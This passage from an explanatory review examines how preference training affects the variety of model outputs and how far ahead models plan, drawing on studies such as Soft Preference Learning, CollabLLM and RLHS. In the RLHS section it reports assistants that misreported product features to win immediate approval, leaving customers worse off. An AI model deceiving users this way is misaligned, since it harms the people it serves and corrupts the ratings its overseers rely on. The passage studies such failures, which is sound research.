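| A | 0.4 | 25% | 33% | 86.5% |
| B | 0.2 | 25% | 27% | 11.7% |
| C | 0 | 25% | 22% | 1.6% |
| D | −0.2 | 25% | 18% | 0.2% |

Raters would choose A over D only about 65% of the time, yet D falls from one in four answers to about one in 470.

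Slocum and colleagues apply this to a hard geometry problem. In their example, 60% of the preferred solutions reason from shapes and theorems and 40% turn the points into coordinates, but only coordinates will solve this problem. A model that used coordinates 40% of the time would almost certainly try them within 16 attempts. A model trained with β = 0.1 uses them 1.7% of the time and has a 24% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts.

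These figures are for the optimum, and they assume that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly.

### Separating the two jobs of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy writes responses that are improbable under the reference model. With a single coefficient, a developer who wants more variety also has to accept a stronger pull towards the reference model. Slocum and colleagues gave each quantity its own coefficient, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

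maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary objective. In the example with hypotheses A and B, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%. Raising α to 1 brings it back to 60%.

The KL penalty preserves some variety, but at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve much. Without it, the optimum would be even narrower, with all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety, which is a slightly odd way to describe its effect.

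The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on maths. They used preference data from AI feedback to train one copy of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and other copies with Soft Preference Learning. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each of 200 grade-school problems and 200 problems from a harder set, and the team counted a problem as solved if any solution was right. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, which had taken another Mistral model more than 64 attempts, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% with all 128 solutions and needed only 84 to match DPO's result with 128.

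Raising the sampling temperature is the usual way to get more variety. It flattens the probability distribution over each next token. This helped on hard problems too, but Soft Preference Learning still did 4% better on the grade-school problems. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common at every position, and one bad token can spoil a solution. Changing α flattens the probabilities of whole responses and keeps their order, so the best response stays the most likely.

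One setting that did fairly well throughout had α at only 1.2 times β. By the formula, that would raise the share of coordinate solutions from 1.7% to 3.3%. Doubling the frequency of a rare approach matters a lot over 128 attempts but hardly at all over one. The experiment compared two kinds of preference training, so it doesn't show whether DPO made the model worse at hard problems.

### A bias towards the familiar

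The argument so far requires only that raters slightly prefer some hypotheses to others, but they might also dislike unfamiliar ones in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls raters' systematic preference for familiar text "typicality bias", and traces the loss of variety to the preference data as well as to the training algorithm.

Even a small bias of this kind would compound the narrowing. Suppose the score includes a bonus of a · log π_ref, so that responses gain a little for being likely under the reference model. The optimum then becomes

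π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β) · exp(quality/β)

Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the reference model proposes the more familiar one 90% of the time. With a = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, so the odds of the familiar hypothesis rise from 9:1 to 27:1 and its share rises to 96%. This would happen even if every rater thought the two hypotheses equally sound. This effect is also closer to what critics have in mind, because it penalises an idea for being unusual.

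The guide recommends Verbalized Sampling, a remedy from 2025 that needs no retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks from the list according to those probabilities, instead of asking for one joke many times.

The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers at once. It measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions each prompt covered when the model could give up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 93% with the plain request and 78% with Verbalized Sampling, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 89%. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised Llama's coverage slightly and lowered GPT-4o's.

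With the plain request, ten answers covered nearly eight times as much as one, so the models rarely repeated themselves within a list. A model that gives the same explanation in twenty separate conversations may still know others and give them when asked for several. Much of the narrowing may therefore affect what a model says first rather than what it knows. But the test used simple questions with known answers, and a model may run out of new hypotheses much sooner on an open problem.

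Asking several models instead of one may widen the range of hypotheses less than people expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Preference training may not be the cause, since the models also share much of their training data.

### Variety before and after training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT summaries.

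Another measure used a classifier to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other, and found no meaningful difference between the two versions. Contradiction is a fair sign that two answers propose different things, so this is some evidence against narrowing. The evidence is limited because summaries of the same post have little reason to disagree.

RLHF also made the model better at unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model wrote better summaries than the SFT model, even of news articles, which it hadn't trained on. In the instruction-following models, RLHF's advantage was largest on instructions with several steps, which differed most from the training data. The team found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models' answers, but the measures suit short texts and these answers were long.

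Two of the results complicate the explanation. First, Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, without reinforcement learning. Across posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, or more so, while those from RLHF were slightly less varied. The reward model's scoring can't fully explain that loss, so the reinforcement learning must have contributed. Second, when they raised the KL penalty, variety fell, although the formula for the optimum predicts a rise. A run that stops short of the optimum needn't follow the formula, so the formula can't be relied on to predict the results of real training runs.

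In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected these differently.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, studied variety in concepts by treating repeated runs of a model as a population of simulated people. They asked 150 simulated people, twice each, which colour they associated with each of 199 words. Real people score 15.82 on their index, which compares how much one person's answers vary with how much answers vary between people. None of the models came close to that score, and the kinds of preference training they studied lowered the models' scores by about 0.5.

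A second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that the population held more than one concept of each word. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment training lowered it by about 0.08 in models.

Both drops are statistically clear, but alignment explains only a small part of the gap between models and people, since the unaligned versions mostly fell well short too. The study is also weak evidence about training on human preferences, because in four of its five model pairs the aligned version was trained on preferences supplied by other models. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and its RLHF-trained chat version, but Murthy and colleagues had to drop the base model from both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid.

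### Counting only the answers that work

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only distinct answers that met a standard of quality, because a model can produce varied answers that are nonsense. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and produced output on every test. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every test.

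For example, an SFT model might write 32 programs, of which 12 are valid and 10 are both valid and distinct. After preference training, the model might write 24 valid programs, 15 of them distinct. More of the valid programs are duplicates, but the user still gets five extra distinct programs that work.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models and their Tülu versions. These are the changes in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where anything above 0.8 counts as large:

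| Measure, for programs | SFT → DPO | SFT → reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.51 | +3.19 |
| Distinct valid programs | +0.39 | +2.49 |
| Variety of syntax | −0.90 | −2.43 |
| Variety of wording | −0.63 | −1.20 |

Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference training increases useful variety, but the evidence for programs is weaker. The two gains from DPO could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15 and 0.27). The large gains are in the last column. The models there must be Tülu 3, because the study avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's own. Tülu 3 was trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable correctness, and the figures don't separate the effect of preference training from the effect of rewarding correctness.

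DPO did better on stories, where it produced a large and statistically clear increase in useful variety. But the variety score for each pair of stories multiplies both quality ratings by how different the stories are, so if both ratings rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the score goes up even when the difference shrinks by two-fifths. After DPO the stories were better, but the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated them as more alike. This may satisfy a reader who wants a good story but not one who wants an original premise.

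Narrowing is useful when it removes bad candidates. Suppose raters choose a sound explanation over an unsound one 65% of the time and err at random otherwise. A model that matched their choices would give the unsound explanation 35% of the time. A model trained at β = 0.1 would give it 0.2% of the time, because the exponent works like a vote among many raters. Raters disagreed about 37% of the pairs in the HH-RLHF dataset, much of it probably through random error, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps to remove such noise.

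When the majority shares a mistake, the same exponent removes the right explanation instead.

### The same dispute over verifiable rewards

The fiercest debate about narrowing concerns models trained with verifiable rewards. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that these models beat their base models on the first attempt but fall behind when both get enough attempts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) cites several studies that found this pattern and gives 512 as an example of a large enough number of attempts.

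Two made-up problems show how the lines can cross. A base model solves each of them 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time:

| Attempts | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 512 | 100% | 70% |

The base model could lead at 512 attempts without reasoning better, because pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance of guessing it at least once in 512 attempts. Pass@k also depends on someone being able to recognise the right answer. An answer key makes this easy in maths, but a scientist who can test only three hypotheses gains little from a model that proposes 512.

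NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) argued in reply that longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't solve in any number of attempts. Both findings can be true, since the outcome may depend on how long training lasts, which problems it uses and how well it preserves variety.

Song and colleagues counted the questions a Llama or Qwen model solved over the course of training and the different answers it gave, then compared these totals with those from an equal number of samples from the untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but it slowed down and ended with fewer solved than the untrained model. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions couldn't have caused this directly, because GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero when all of them are wrong. The narrowing must have spread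 from solved questions through the shared weights.

Their remedy is a bonus for unusual final answers:

bonus = min(1, √(1/N)) − 0.5

N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The bonus is +0.5 the first time, zero the fourth time and −0.25 the sixteenth, and it doesn't apply when every answer in the group is right. With a version of the bonus that left out the −0.5, the model solved more of the training questions but didn't reliably do better on new ones. The version with the −0.5, and another that penalises repeated answers within a group, beat ordinary GRPO on test problems at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32.

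The method relies on counting distinct answers. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 per question on average, even with many samples. Explanations of why a website is slow can't be counted this easily, and a developer who rewarded unusual ones would need a way to distinguish new ideas from rewordings of old ones.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that reasoning traces narrow as well as answers. They trained a Qwen model on maths and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training problems at several points during training. Variety of wording and meaning fell steadily, and so did the contradiction measure that had shown no difference in Kirk and colleagues' summaries. By the end, most problems had two to four recurring patterns of reasoning. The narrowing was stronger on training problems, 45% of which had at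 most two patterns, compared with 22% of new problems.

These results show that reinforcement learning can narrow a model's ideas even when no human rates its answers. They are not evidence about the effect of human preferences. If a model becomes less varied after RLHF, that alone is weak evidence that raters penalised unusual thinking.

### Working out a hidden rule

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested how models form hypotheses more directly than studies of summaries, stories or maths answers do. They gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to work out the rules, some standard and some invented. In one version of poker, five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. GPT-4o suggested that a pattern based on primes could win. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 spent over two and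 a half minutes reasoning and answered that the hand with more distinct ranks wins.

Most models got more than 90% of the standard rules right. The four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four ordinary chat models on the invented rules. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

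Jin and colleagues explain this with a model of how mistakes build up. Each reasoning step asks a question, gets a noisy answer and shifts the current belief. The error in the belief changes like this:

new error = (1 − γα) · old error − γ · noise

Here γ is the size of the shift and α is the question's relevance, from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.5, a good question (α = 0.8) removes 40% of the error, while a misleading one (α = −0.4) adds 20%. Reasoning reduces the error until the accumulated noise outweighs what further steps can correct. Prompts that structured the reasoning more clearly and limited its length improved accuracy without retraining. If this account is right, a dead end can make a hypothesis worse when later steps build on it, which counts against the premise that dead ends help with hard problems.

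However, the comparison between models is poor. Jin and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the far larger DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Max, and Grok-3-Mini with Grok-2, so size could account for much of the difference in those pairs. GPT-4o also judged whether each proposed rule matched the true one, and it may have favored rules phrased the way it would phrase them. The task asked for one set of rules, so it tested whether a model's hypothesis was right but didn't measure how many others the model could have proposed.

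Chenglei Si and colleagues tested variety more directly in 2024 by having a language model generate thousands of research ideas, and found that most were duplicates. Neither their study nor Jin and colleagues' compares the same model before and after preference training, so neither measures the training's effect on hypotheses of this kind.

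## Does preference training shorten the horizon over which a model plans?

Planning means choosing what to do now for what it makes possible later. A model writing a long report needs an introduction that suits the conclusion. In a conversation, it may do better to ask what the user wants before starting work. When it uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, it may have to take hundreds of actions, and an early mistake can ruin all the later ones.

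Preference training could weaken a model's ability to look ahead, or it could leave that ability intact but reward the model for ignoring whatever happens after the rating. Most of the evidence is about the second problem, which developers can fix by changing when they collect the ratings.

### Planning within one answer

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their preference-trained versions. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, news stories and chat transcripts. The preference-trained versions did worse, even on chat transcripts, and still did worse after the researchers fine-tuned both versions on the collection being tested.

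Poor prediction scores can come from overconfident probabilities, so the researchers also ran a test that uses only the order of a model's guesses. The model had to supply the last word of a story passage:

| Llama 2 model | Wrong guesses ranked above the right one | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 7.62 | 68.4% |
| 7B chat | 9.99 | 56.7% |
| 70B base | 6.18 | 67.6% |
| 70B chat | 8.64 | 66.5% |

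So the chat models had lost some ability to predict text written by people. That could hurt planning, which depends on predicting what will happen next.

But the chat models' own answers were far more predictable. When a chat model continued its own text, its likeliest next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues then sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that the chat and base models' answers were about equally varied in their short word sequences. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a chat model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the base model's share. The shared passages tended to come in the same order, with other text in between, and Li and colleagues interpreted them as an implicit blueprint that keeps a long answer coherent.

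Such a blueprint might help because a base model that samples one incoherent token may carry on from it and drift further off course. If each token has a 0.1% chance of starting such a drift, only 37% of 1,000-token answers avoid it. If the chance is 0.01%, 90% do. Preference training may let a model write coherently for longer by concentrating probability on familiar passages, but this reduces variety, as described in the last section.

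The repeated passages are weak evidence of planning, though, because stock phrases and a standard essay format would also produce them. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activations, and it did better on the chat model's text than on the base model's. But it predicted at most three tokens past the next one, which is far too few to reveal an outline, and predictable text makes the task easier even without planning. The comparison also lacks a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so the example answers used in fine-tuning may have taught the format before preference training began.

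Li and colleagues suspect that a model of fixed size must always give up some ability to predict in order to get better at acting. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives some reason to doubt that. The team trained models to predict how an environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. They report that using this training as a warm-up improved results on seven tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions). Both findings can be right, because predicting a terminal's output is a much narrower skill than predicting any document on the internet. A developer could restore the predictive abilities an agent needs without restoring all of the base model's.

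### Do ratings reward the opening or the whole answer?

Preference data may contain little information about how an answer ends. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the answers in three preference datasets down to their opening parts and trained reward models on what remained. These are the reward models' scores, in per cent, on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model picks the better answer:

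| Dataset | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Using only the first half of each answer matched or beat using full answers on two datasets and nearly matched it on the third. But some category scores changed more than the totals. With half of each Skywork answer, the score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%.

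DPO gave a similar result. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval of 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full answers and 25.2% after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter produced no gain. Qi and colleagues compared a different DPO model with its reference model and found that the two differed most in the first tokens of an answer and much less later on.

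If a reward model learns mainly from openings, training puts little pressure on a model to build towards a good ending. But an opening can also represent the whole answer well. In the paper's example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, the first sentence of each answer is enough to tell which one is right. Cutting both answers by the same percentage also leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model could still learn the usual bias towards length. Changing the first sentence can also change everything after it. The experiments didn't test whether long answers became less coherent, which they would have to do to support a claim about planning.

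### Why one rating can't credit a good question

In ordinary preference training, the conversation so far is the prompt and the model's next reply is the response. The reply's score trains only the tokens in that reply. If the model asks a question that helps it give an excellent answer three turns later, the question gets no credit for that answer and is scored only as it stood before it had helped anyone. Giving every token in a reply the same credit is crude, but it still trains the whole reply, whereas no credit from a later reply reaches an earlier one.

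Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. If the model answers at once, it is right half the time. If it first asks which meaning the user intended, it is right 95% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and the extra exchange takes off 0.1, asking is worth 0.85 points on average and answering at once is worth 0.5. But a rater who compares only the two immediate replies sees a finished answer next to a question, and may well choose the answer.

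Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that it is very hard for a rater to guess how a conversation will go without seeing how the user responds and what the model does with the response.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. A judge model rating immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A correctness check gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When Wu and colleagues simulated the next two or three turns and evaluated the result, the question scored much higher.

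### Training on whole conversations

The obvious remedy is to compare whole conversations. In the method that Shani and colleagues developed, the policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model judges which one turned out better. The value of a reply is then

Q(x, y) = E[P(the finished conversation beats one by π′) − α · Σ KL]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the next reply and π′ is the comparison policy, which is the current policy itself. The sum is over the KL penalties from this turn to the end, and α sets their weight. A clarifying question has a high value if conversations that contain it tend to end well.

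They tested this on simulated lessons, where a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model with its own preferred way of learning. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the results. The figures show how often it preferred the first model named in each row, in per cent:

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against SFT | 79.4 | 70.5 |
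| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| Direct multi-turn preferences against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

Training on ratings of one turn at a time made the teacher considerably better than it was before RLHF, but training on whole lessons improved it more. The models were small and of an older design, and no people took part as students or judges.

Delaying the judgement was not enough by itself. In one single-turn baseline, Shani and colleagues played out the lesson after each of two candidate replies and preferred the reply whose lesson ended better. According to a smaller judge model, this baseline did no better than rating the replies immediately, winning 48.5% of comparisons. They suggest that such labels go out of date because they are based on how lessons end under the old policy, which keeps changing.

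CollabLLM deals with this by simulating new conversations as the model trains. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the model can't see, and each reply earns the average score of the conversations that follow it. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for the number of tokens and a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model under a prompt that encouraged questions:

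| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between two and four points.

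Neither comparison model in this table was trained on immediate ratings in the experiment, so the table doesn't measure the harm those ratings do. Wu and colleagues tested that separately on the document task. They trained some models on a score with the same components but no simulated future, and others on an immediate helpfulness rating. Both kinds did worse than the models trained on simulated futures in document quality, conversation length and engagement. The first kind differed only in how much of the conversation the score covered, which is good evidence that the short horizon itself did harm.

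The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a task it hadn't trained on. Given ambiguous questions about a passage, it asked 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the untrained model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also became more likely to ask when it didn't need to, answering clear questions directly 72% of the time, down from 90%.

In a study of 201 people who wrote a document with an assistant's help, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the model before CollabLLM training. Ratings of the original model declined between the sixth and ninth turns, which ratings of the first reply alone would not have shown.

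### Ratings after the consequences

Some consequences appear only after the conversation has ended, as they did for customers of the shopping assistants that invented product features. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested the effect of delaying the rating.

The chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer couldn't see them and had to ask about the one feature they needed, such as an 8K screen. In the RLHF condition, an evaluator compared two conversations as soon as they finished. In the RLHS condition, a language model simulated what the customer bought and whether it had the feature before the evaluator chose between the conversations. Llama 3.1 70B was the evaluator in both conditions.

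Liang and colleagues measured the customer's true benefit, or utility, by what happened in the end:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

During PPO training on immediate ratings, utility fell steadily while satisfaction rose. The final Llama 2 7B model had a utility of −0.71, which means its customers would have been better off leaving the shop. The model trained on hindsight ratings reached +0.18. DPO produced a similar gap, with −0.51 for immediate ratings and +0.18 for hindsight ratings. PPO still reached +0.12 when the small assistant model predicted the outcomes itself, so the simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate.

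They then had 200 people use Llama 3 8B assistants trained with DPO:

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the one that gave better advice.

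Liang and colleagues also worked out how much an early rating can miss. Suppose an evaluator sees N steps of what follows, each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step varies by at most R. The unseen steps can then change the total by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, that is 9 points for a rating at N = 0, about 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.4 after 30. This assumes that the evaluator sees the true outcomes. If the outcomes are simulated, the simulation adds errors that waiting longer doesn't remove.

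This is the clearest evidence that preference training can make a model serve people's long-term interests worse, because utility fell during the training itself. But both conditions used preference training and one raised utility, so the timing of the ratings caused the drop. The experiment also doesn't show a loss of planning ability. The assistant was given the correct product features and misreported them, and avoiding that error takes no foresight. All the training labels came from a language model, and the shop was designed so that customers couldn't check anything before buying.

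### Small errors over many actions

For an agent that works through a long series of actions, even a tiny loss of reliability matters. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a chance p of success per step gives p^n over n steps. The number of steps an agent can manage with a 50% chance of success is ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
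|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 98% | 13% | 34 |

If an agent's accuracy per step fell from 99.5% to 99%, it would complete about half as many steps before making an error. Most before-and-after comparisons of preference training would miss that drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a developer would need to test about 4,700 independent steps from each checkpoint, whereas the AIME math exam has only 30 problems a year.

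The formula overstates the damage from errors if an agent notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, a 1% error rate does no more damage than a 0.5% rate without repairs. Dead ends and second thoughts should be most useful for this kind of correction, so a grader that discouraged them could do more harm in long tasks than in short ones. None of the experiments here test that directly.

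A model's early errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and everything else they needed for a long but simple task. At each turn, the model looked up some numbers and added them to a running total. Accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes in later turns. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this effect and could carry out much longer tasks. The study compared finished models of different sizes, with and without reasoning, so it didn't isolate the effect of preference training.

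In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) studied short-sighted choices more directly. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with unknown rewards. A good player tries the buttons enough times to find the best one, but the models tended to settle early on whichever had given the highest reward so far. In one test, the model worked out the right strategy in 87% of its reasoning traces. Even when its reasoning was correct, it chose the greedy option 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21% of the time.

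One would expect this greedy behavior from a model trained on immediate approval, but it could also come from pretraining, where text rarely records somebody patiently testing every option. Schmied and colleagues didn't compare checkpoints from before and after preference training, so their study can't separate the two explanations. They did show that reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards made the models explore more, so the remedy was again a reward that depended on later results.

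### What measured task horizons show

Current models can complete long tasks, which would be unlikely if preference training crippled long-range planning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025, though a later correction cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

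Anthropic's risk report disclosed that preference models were among the graders in Mythos Preview's training. The mixture of training that produced the model therefore can't have crippled its performance on long tasks. However, METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they provide little evidence about whether a model will stop to ask what a user wants when the request is unclear.

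The figures also don't measure how the same models would do without preference training. Larger models and more training on verifiable rewards could easily outweigh any loss it causes. METR's January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, if preference training halved every model's horizon, it would set progress back by about three months, and the doubling time would stay the same.
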